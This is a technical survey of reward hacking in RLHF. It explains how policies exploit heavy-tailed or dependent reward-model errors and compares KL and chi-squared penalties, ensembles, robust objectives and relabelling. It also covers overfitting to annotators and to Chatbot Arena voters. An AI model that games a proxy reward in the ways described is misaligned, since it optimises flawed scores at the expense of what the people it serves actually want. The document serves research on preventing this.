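Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a light tail, the change in its average approaches zero as the KL divergence approaches zero. So when the true reward has a light tail and the errors have a heavy one, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward returns to the reference policy's level.

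The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it does not show that training finds them. With a fixed beta, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the divergence grows along with the reward, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that targets a chosen divergence, as in OpenAI's 2019 project. With the divergence fixed, making rare errors more extreme may raise the proxy reward more than improving ordinary answers would.

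Bounding the reward prevents the extreme case, because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. A rubric score between 0 and 1 is already bounded, and developers can clip an unbounded score. But clipping removes differences between extreme outcomes, which is a problem when those differences matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

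### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as beta falls to zero.

The weak point is the assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. These errors have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 2 and a light tail. Yet a proxy reward above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error as from an excellent response. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards therefore leaves the average true reward at about 1 or below.

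The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found none that would help a policy much. Producing the best string 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the policy's average reward by less than 0.03.

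These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and the distribution of total scores does not directly show the distribution of errors. The results also make the over-optimisation in the 2022 experiments harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward are dependent, so that the responses a reward model most overrates tend to be bad, which a KL penalty does not correct for.

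### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

For the harmful response that became a thousand times likelier, the chi-squared divergence is about 1.0, compared with 0.0059 for KL. Making the response another ten times likelier multiplies the KL divergence by 14 and the chi-squared divergence by 100. In the power-law example, the chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to 100 million as KL falls towards zero, so with a chi-squared penalty the policy can no longer reach a high proxy reward while incurring only a small penalty.

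The choice of penalty also changes the optimal policy, in which a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward under KL but linearly under chi-squared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if rewards range from 0 to $R$, KL can multiply a response's probability by up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$, while a penalty combining chi-squared and KL limits the factor to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

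The earlier three-response example shows the difference. A is dull, B is good, and C is a rare bad answer that the reward model overrates.

| Penalty | A | B | C | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, beta 1.3 (best for KL) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| KL, beta 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.04 |
| Chi-squared, beta 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Chi-squared, beta 0.16 (best for chi-squared) | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
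| Chi-squared, beta 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.29 | −0.03 |

The chi-squared penalty lets the policy shift a long way towards B, which the reference policy already gives 29% of the time, while limiting the shift towards C. It still fails if beta is too low, and it also limits good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy with beta at 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time under the KL penalty but only 6% under chi-squared.

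### What the penalty guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending with less true reward than the reference policy had. Let $c$ be the correlation, and measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

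$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If both rewards are standardised, the proxy equals $c$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting this maximum increase from the proxy gain and dividing by $c$ gives the bound. The argument requires finite variances, but not light tails or independence.

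With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.43 when chi-squared is 2. When chi-squared is 10, the bound falls to −0.42, so improvement isn't guaranteed. Real reward models may correlate less well. If both rewards were normally distributed, a reward model that ranked 75% of pairs in the same order as the true reward would have a correlation of about 0.71. At that correlation, the bound is positive only if the proxy gain is at least 71% of the largest gain possible at the given chi-squared divergence. A developer also has to estimate the correlation, which requires human ratings of the reference policy's responses.

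Huang and colleagues give a related guarantee for training on a fixed set of comparisons. If a reward model has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on pairs of responses from the reference policy, its average error under a new policy is at most about $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. Penalising this divergence therefore discourages the policy from moving towards responses that the data barely cover. The full guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class can represent the ideal solution.

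Rényi divergences offer similar protection. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and higher orders give large probability ratios even more weight. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting such a divergence keeps the possible reward gain finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit can fail to do so. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that search for high-scoring token strings, higher orders kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

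### How chi-squared performs in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and measured true reward with a larger one. The figures are medians over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Most of the benefit came from having any penalty. The difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs, although the chi-squared results varied less.

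Huang and colleagues built the penalty into DPO by changing one line of its loss, replacing the log ratio with the ratio plus the log ratio. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with baseline summaries.

| Beta | Epochs | DPO win rate | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
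| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At DPO's usual settings, the two methods did about equally well. The chi-squared method helped when training was too long or beta too low, so in this experiment it reduced the harm from poor tuning but didn't clearly improve the best result.

The gains may be larger for agents that act over many steps, where small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulator of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty on individual actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the overall mix of situations and actions raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward itself. Estimating the chi-squared divergence required training an extra network alongside the policy.

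### Other divergences

KL and chi-squared both belong to the family of f-divergences, which average some convex function $f$ of the probability ratio over the reference policy's responses. Reverse KL uses $x \log x$, forward KL uses $-\log x$, and chi-squared uses $(x-1)^2$. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the optimal policy for a range of them:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

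Here $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The faster the slope $f'$ rises with the ratio, the less a high reward can multiply a response's probability. The formula does not cover a pure chi-squared penalty, which can set some probabilities to exactly zero, as it did for A in the example. Huang and colleagues kept a KL term in their loss for this reason.

Wu and colleagues also analyse training that collects a new comparison in every round. With one of their algorithms, the total shortfall from the best penalised policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whichever of these divergences the developer uses. But their proof assumes that the set of possible reward models contains the true reward, so enough comparisons will correct every error that matters. We can therefore learn little from it about which penalty protects best against an error that persists.

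### The objection that a penalty leaves the reward unrepaired

Every penalty discussed so far keeps the same faulty reward and limits how far the policy can optimise it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such limits suppress useful improvement and "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". The same trade-off appears even with verifiable rewards. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that betas up to 0.1 only delayed a fall in test scores, while a beta of 1 prevented the fall but also stopped the model improving.

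Training still needs some limit after the reward is repaired, although the objection is right that a penalty cannot distinguish a good new response from a bad one. People can compare only a small share of possible responses, so every learned reward has errors somewhere, and training tends to find those that raise the score. Wang and colleagues' method has no KL penalty in its objective, but it still needs an estimate of how wrong the reward could be, and one version uses the policy's KL divergence to set that estimate.

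### Ensembles and pessimism

One way to find likely errors is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. The scores should be similar for responses like those in the training comparisons and diverge for unfamiliar ones. A pessimistic reward subtracts some measure of this spread from the average score. Suppose three models give one response scores of 5, 1 and 0, and a second response scores of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. The first response has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.5. After subtracting one standard deviation, the first scores −0.2 and the second scores 1.4.

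Disagreement can also show where new human labels would help most. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained one language model to write a response and another to write an alternative that makes an ensemble disagree as much as possible about which is better. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, this produced more comparisons on which the ensemble both disagreed strongly and got the preference wrong.

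Ensembles multiply the compute needed to train and run the reward model. They also miss mistakes that all the members share. If every annotator favoured confident answers, every member trained on their choices would probably give those answers higher scores too.

### Robust objectives

A robust objective makes pessimism explicit. The developer specifies a set of rewards that could be the true one, and training looks for a policy that does well even under the worst of them. In Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the set contains every reward with a given correlation $c$ to the proxy. This gives a tighter bound than that of Laidlaw and colleagues:

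$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; c\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

When the proxy gain is positive, the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new bound guarantees a larger improvement but not in more cases. Across several simulated environments, policies trained on the new objective, which targets worst-case returns, had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. They also had higher average rewards over a wide range of correlations.

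Planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same possible scores. If the scores for a prompt may be wrong by a total of $\delta$, the worst-case regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the proxy reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. The middle term is large when a high-scoring response has little probability, so the policy hedges between several high scorers.

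In the main experiment, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with a standard worst-case objective. The method only adds a small bonus to GRPO's rewards, so it takes much less compute than an ensemble. However, it allows for an equally large error on every response, familiar or not. In the three-response example, the reward model overrates C by 4. Even with $\delta$ set to exactly 4, the ideal policy gives C 75% of the time and B 25%, for a true reward of −0.5, which is better than always giving C but worse than the reference policy.

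### Retraining the reward model on new comparisons

Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's responses can correct errors in the reward. But this is the most expensive remedy, because each round needs new labels and another training run.

The timing of the comparisons matters. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied a developer who can afford only one batch of expert labels before the final training run. Responses sampled from the model before training will seldom include the rare ones that the reward overrates. The paper proposes envelope sampling, which means first working out which policy the current reward would produce, then labelling samples from that policy with extra weight on its less likely responses. The developer uses these labels to correct the reward, then trains again from the original model.

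They compare the two approaches in a simplified setting with one good response and $K$ bad ones that the reward overrates. The original model gives a bad response with total probability $\epsilon$, and each label corrects only its own response. With $K = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, their theorem implies that about 7,100 labels on the original model's responses would, with 95% probability, still leave errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 1,540 labels from envelope sampling would correct every error with the same probability. If $\epsilon$ falls to 0.1%, even 71,000 labels on the original model's responses are too few, but about 1,540 from envelope sampling are still enough. A real reward model generalises from each label to similar responses, so it could need far fewer labels.

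In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the reward with labels from envelope sampling reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the original model's responses did not. The method assumes that the true reward is not too far from the current one. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually cannot verify this. The method also requires sampling from the policy that exploits the current reward, which usually means an extra training run, though that run needs no human labels.

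## Testing for overfitting to the annotators who supplied the data

A test of whether a policy suits people other than the annotators who supplied its data needs new judges, and the result depends on who they are. New annotators from the same pool show whether the reward model has learned the quirks of particular individuals, while annotators from a different pool show whether it has learned tastes that the first pool shares. The finished model's users may differ from both groups, because they write their own prompts and know what they wanted.

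### OpenAI's two tests with held-out annotators

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the left-out annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups.

The gap of 2.8 points is small but larger than the stated uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 points. Since every group was left out in turn, the gap can't be due to one group having harder comparisons. The reward models therefore seem to have learned a little about individual annotators. This assumes that the 72.4% comes from comparisons that were also kept out of training. Otherwise, part of the gap is ordinary overfitting to those comparisons.

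For the other test, which used the finished models, OpenAI hired separate annotators from the same vendors, without a screening test, to compare responses. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. This is good evidence that the improvement over GPT-3 did not depend on one team's taste.

However, GPT-3 was easy to beat. It had not been trained to follow instructions, and people with very different tastes can agree that a response that attempts the task is better than one that doesn't. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and said it left open how the models would perform with broader groups of users, or on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

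The annotators in the five-group test were also more alike than a random sample of contractors. OpenAI had chosen them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on rankings and on flagging sensitive text, with a rough cutoff of 75%. People with unusual tastes were therefore less likely to be in any of the five groups.

The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the training team did (77.3% compared with 72.6%), which implies a higher ceiling on accuracy. By the earlier formula, a perfect reward model would match their individual choices between 77.3% and 86.9% of the time, so a score of 72.4% would be at least 4.9 points short. However, the two groups may not have judged equally difficult comparisons, and most of the training comparisons had only one label. The agreement rates therefore don't show whether the groups had different preferences.

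Neither test included judgements from the users themselves. Annotators judged the responses without knowing the context, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator could misread what the user had meant.

### What a test within one pool can miss

Suppose groups A and B prefer different responses on 30% of comparisons, and everyone within a group agrees. All the training annotators come from A, and the reward model learns their preferences perfectly. It then scores 100% on both the training annotators and held-out annotators from A, so cross-validation shows no gap, but its accuracy on B is 70%.

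The same thing happens when people are less consistent. If each annotator follows their group's view 85% of the time, two annotators from group A agree on 74.5% of comparisons, which is close to the rate for InstructGPT's team.

| Test annotators | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of a perfect model of A |
|---|---|---|
| Training annotators, from A | 85% | 85% |
| Held-out annotators, from A | 85% | 85% |
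| Annotators from B | 85% | 64% |

Adding a few people from B to the training data may not help. If they supply 20% of the labels, A's choice still gets 71% of the votes on the disputed comparisons, so a single reward model will still rank those responses as A does. Its average accuracy is then 80.8% on both training and held-out annotators, so there is still no gap between them. The average also doesn't show that accuracy for B is 64%.

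Comparing a policy with a weak baseline can also hide overfitting to the annotators. If groups A and B agree on 95% of the comparisons between a new policy and GPT-3, the win rates they give the policy can differ by at most five points. The two groups need to compare policies of similar quality for differences in their taste to show.

### How a model can learn who the annotator was

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, showed how strongly a dataset can reflect the people who made it. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each of three language-understanding datasets in which crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the model's accuracy, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. They then tested the model on examples from people whose writing was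 not in its training data, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity | Largest drop on unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 9.5 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 4.6 points |

The model could often identify an example's author from the text alone. One annotator wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that annotator's examples with an F1 score of 0.8.

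Some annotators might write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of one annotator's examples into the training set while keeping the set the same size. If difficulty were the only problem, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points. It hardly changed on MNLI, which has far more examples and relies less on a few prolific annotators. The researchers advised using different annotators for the training and test sets.

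In RLHF, annotators mostly choose between responses that a model wrote, so the effect may be weaker. But annotators can still be identifiable from the prompts they write. Annotators wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. If they also ranked the responses to their own prompts, the reward model could have learned to identify a person's prompts and score the responses by that person's preferences.

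*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of 1,097 items, describes the generalisation of reward models as "largely unexplored". Its prompts call for a particular style, and it checks whether the reward model favours the response that fits. This tests whether a reward model can respond to a preference expressed in the prompt, but not whether it can predict the choices of new people. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to a test on another pool of annotators. For each of seven countries, including Chile and South Africa, it fine-tunes existing reward models on the preferences of people from that country and evaluates them on the same country's preferences.

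A wider pool of annotators can also make training harder. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on a fixed number of comparisons, labelled by pools of 10 to 100 annotators. Conventional single reward models did worse as the pool grew. The study measured how well the robots performed their tasks, so the result shows that conflicting labels are harder to learn from, but not that a narrow pool represents people better.

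### A test procedure

The developer first splits the data by annotator and by prompt. If the developer holds out a fifth of the annotators and a fifth of the prompts, and the labels are spread evenly, the reward model trains on 64% of the labels. Another 16% come from familiar annotators judging new prompts, and 4% come from new annotators judging new prompts. The difference in accuracy between these two test sets measures overfitting to individuals. Rotating the held-out fifths, as OpenAI did with its annotators, makes use of all the data.

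Next, annotators from each pool label a shared set of comparisons. If each pool labelled a different set, lower accuracy on a new pool might only mean that its comparisons were harder. The shared set also shows how often the majority choices of two pools differ (30% in the example). It should include pairs of responses from the final policy, because a disagreement that was rare in the training data may be common in the policy's own responses.

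Annotators in a pool may all share a distortion unrelated to their values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift with an annotator's state during the work. Held-out annotators working under the same conditions would probably show the same shift, so it helps if they work under different ones. Instructions can also affect a whole pool's labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. To compare pools fairly, the developer should give them the same instructions, and perhaps repeat part of the test with only a minimal description of the task.

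The reward model's accuracy on each pool then needs to be compared with that pool's own ceiling. One estimate of the ceiling is how often one annotator's choice matches the majority choice of the others in the pool. Suppose this figure is 80% for pool A and 70% for pool B, and the reward model scores 72% on A and 66% on B. It scores lower on B, but it is only four points short of the estimate there, compared with eight on A. A majority means little with fewer than three people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, recommends at least three for this reason. With two, the test only shows which of them the language model resembles more.

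Accuracy on comparisons does not show whether people are happy with the policy, so members of each pool should also compare the chosen policy with its closest rival, such as an earlier checkpoint or a policy trained on another pool's choices. Users can do the same with their own prompts. Asking users later whether the answer solved their problem is better than relying on immediate approval, which misled OpenAI about the GPT-4o update.

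### How many annotators the test needs

The number of annotators limits how much a test can reveal, however many comparisons each one labels. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on a sample can be from its loss over the whole population. For a large number of annotators $m$, each labelling $n$ comparisons, the bound is roughly proportional to

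$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}\right)}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across people, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the second term. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person.

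The standard error of a measured accuracy has the same form. The table is based on an assumed average reward model accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between people.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Total labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
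| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same ten people barely improves the estimate. Treating 1,000 labels from ten people as independent would give a margin of error of 2.8 points, half the true margin.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found the same kind of error in simulations based on real ratings. They measured how many ratings it takes to tell a model from a copy with 30% of its outputs randomly changed. In one dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments for toxicity. An analysis that ignored this needed only 500 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy, while one that accounted for the batches needed 2,500.

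To avoid this mistake, the developer needs an anonymous identifier for each annotator that stays the same across comparisons. The developer can then estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling both annotators and comparisons at random, with replacement, and recalculating the accuracy each time. Unlike the table, this margin also accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited common set.

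About 100 people per pool is a reasonable starting point. If each labels 20 comparisons, the pool can supply four labels for each of 500 comparisons. Experience with ranking whole systems suggests similar numbers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared speech systems for Indian languages and found that the ranking became stable with about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. Even with that many raters, small differences between neighbouring systems were still uncertain.

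### Tuning models to Chatbot Arena voters

The preferences of even a very large pool of judges can be a poor guide to everyone else's. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' responses, and the site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the released version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena, which ran the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

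LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AINews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it. The tuning had clearly appealed to Arena voters, but the rankings do not show how other people would have judged the two versions.

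Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules encouraged this kind of tuning, because a company could test many variants and publish only the one that voters liked best. They counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

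Picking the highest score among several partly rewards luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that this difference was within the margin of error. It put the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also rejected the larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation because they depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed.

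LMArena's argument addresses luck, but not overfitting to the voters. If a company picks the variant whose style Arena voters really prefer, new votes from the same public will also favour it. The voters correspond to group A in the two-group example.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena.

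| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain did not carry over to MMLU, which the researchers saw as a sign of overfitting. LMArena objected that the judge on ArenaHard was a language model, so the experiment involved no human votes. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard rankings had closely matched LMArena's own. MMLU is also a weak test of overfitting to voters, since training can make answers more pleasing to everyone without adding to the model's knowledge. A better test would have been to ask people who don't use LMArena to compare the three models.

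The two sides also disagreed about whether fitting the voters is bad. LMArena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on how closely the voters and their prompts resemble a developer's own users and their prompts. Singh and colleagues noted that software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Of the prompts submitted in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company with recent data has already seen some of the prompts used in the next test.

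The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. Scores from private testing remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several variants, and Arena still shares conversation data with them to help improve their models. A developer who tunes a model on this data therefore needs judges from outside the site to compare the tuned and untuned versions, using the judges' own prompts.

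## Whose preferences reward models encode

A test with new annotators can show that a reward model suits some people better than others, but not why. The difference may come from the original annotators, their instructions, the users who supplied the prompts, the responses the annotators judged, or the pretrained model the reward model was built on. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 separate several of these causes and suggest that recruiting different annotators would fix only part of the problem.

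### Datasets that record who is judging

To compare groups, researchers need data that record who made each judgement. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 Pew Research polls into OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for which people answered questions about their backgrounds and values, then talked to chatbots and rated the responses on a sliding scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of the three, Meta's Community Alignment, in which annotators picked the best of four responses.

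| Dataset | People | Countries | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Thousands per poll, in 60 groups | US only | 1,498 survey questions |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 233,319 comparisons |

Kirk and colleagues gave participants no definition of a good response, so the ratings reflect the participants' own standards. InstructGPT's annotators followed OpenAI's instructions, and researchers cannot use their data to separate the annotators' tastes from OpenAI's.

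PRISM also shows that preferences depend on the prompts. Each participant held two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. The ranking of the 21 models changed with the type of conversation, although the same people were judging. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in the open conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. The preferences a developer collects can therefore depend on which users the prompts come from, even if the annotators stay the same.

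People's identities had some effect on what they asked about. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Model rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places when only participants in Africa were counted, and Llama 7B fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted. But rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants also varied a lot, so some of the regional shifts may be noise.

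PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models, notes that PRISM's responses came from models current in 2023. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset on values in several countries, criticises PRISM for its Western slant and lack of variety in values. PLURAL has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has 53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil, counting only prompts that the annotators wrote themselves.

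### The responses people choose between

Suppose two users each tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One would like a reply that draws on their faith, and the other would like a secular one. If both responses in a comparison are secular, neither user's choice reveals which kind they prefer, so the reward model cannot learn it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In a survey separate from the dataset, 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries, chose between responses that expressed different values. The values were placed on two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country, and the average person was near the middle of both scales. The researchers then gave 21 language models the same everyday prompts in English.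 Nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of these sets included a response that expressed traditional values.

To isolate the effect of the responses, the researchers replaced the annotators with an AI judge that always picked the response closest to chosen values, such as traditional ones. They trained Llama models on its choices with several methods, including DPO and GRPO. When they sampled responses in the usual way, even from 21 different models, the trained policies expressed the chosen values hardly more than the original models did. When they instead asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" and trained on the judge's choices among those, the trained policies beat the originals about 70 to 90%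 of the time.

The same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so these win rates don't measure how satisfied people would be. However, they show that even a perfectly consistent annotator can fail to pass on a preference if the comparisons never test it. A developer who recruits a more varied pool of annotators therefore also needs more varied responses for them to compare.

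### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it can keep some of that model's biases after training on human choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest.

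The language models these reward models were built on had the same tendencies. Llama gave relatively high probability to words about achievement and Gemma to words about relationships, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that they needed roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap.

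Training on many human comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Reward models built on Qwen, which favoured relationship words more strongly than Gemma did, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. A Llama and Gemma pair from another project still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though its developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities. One-word answers are a narrow test, but earlier experiments with longer strings gave similar patterns.

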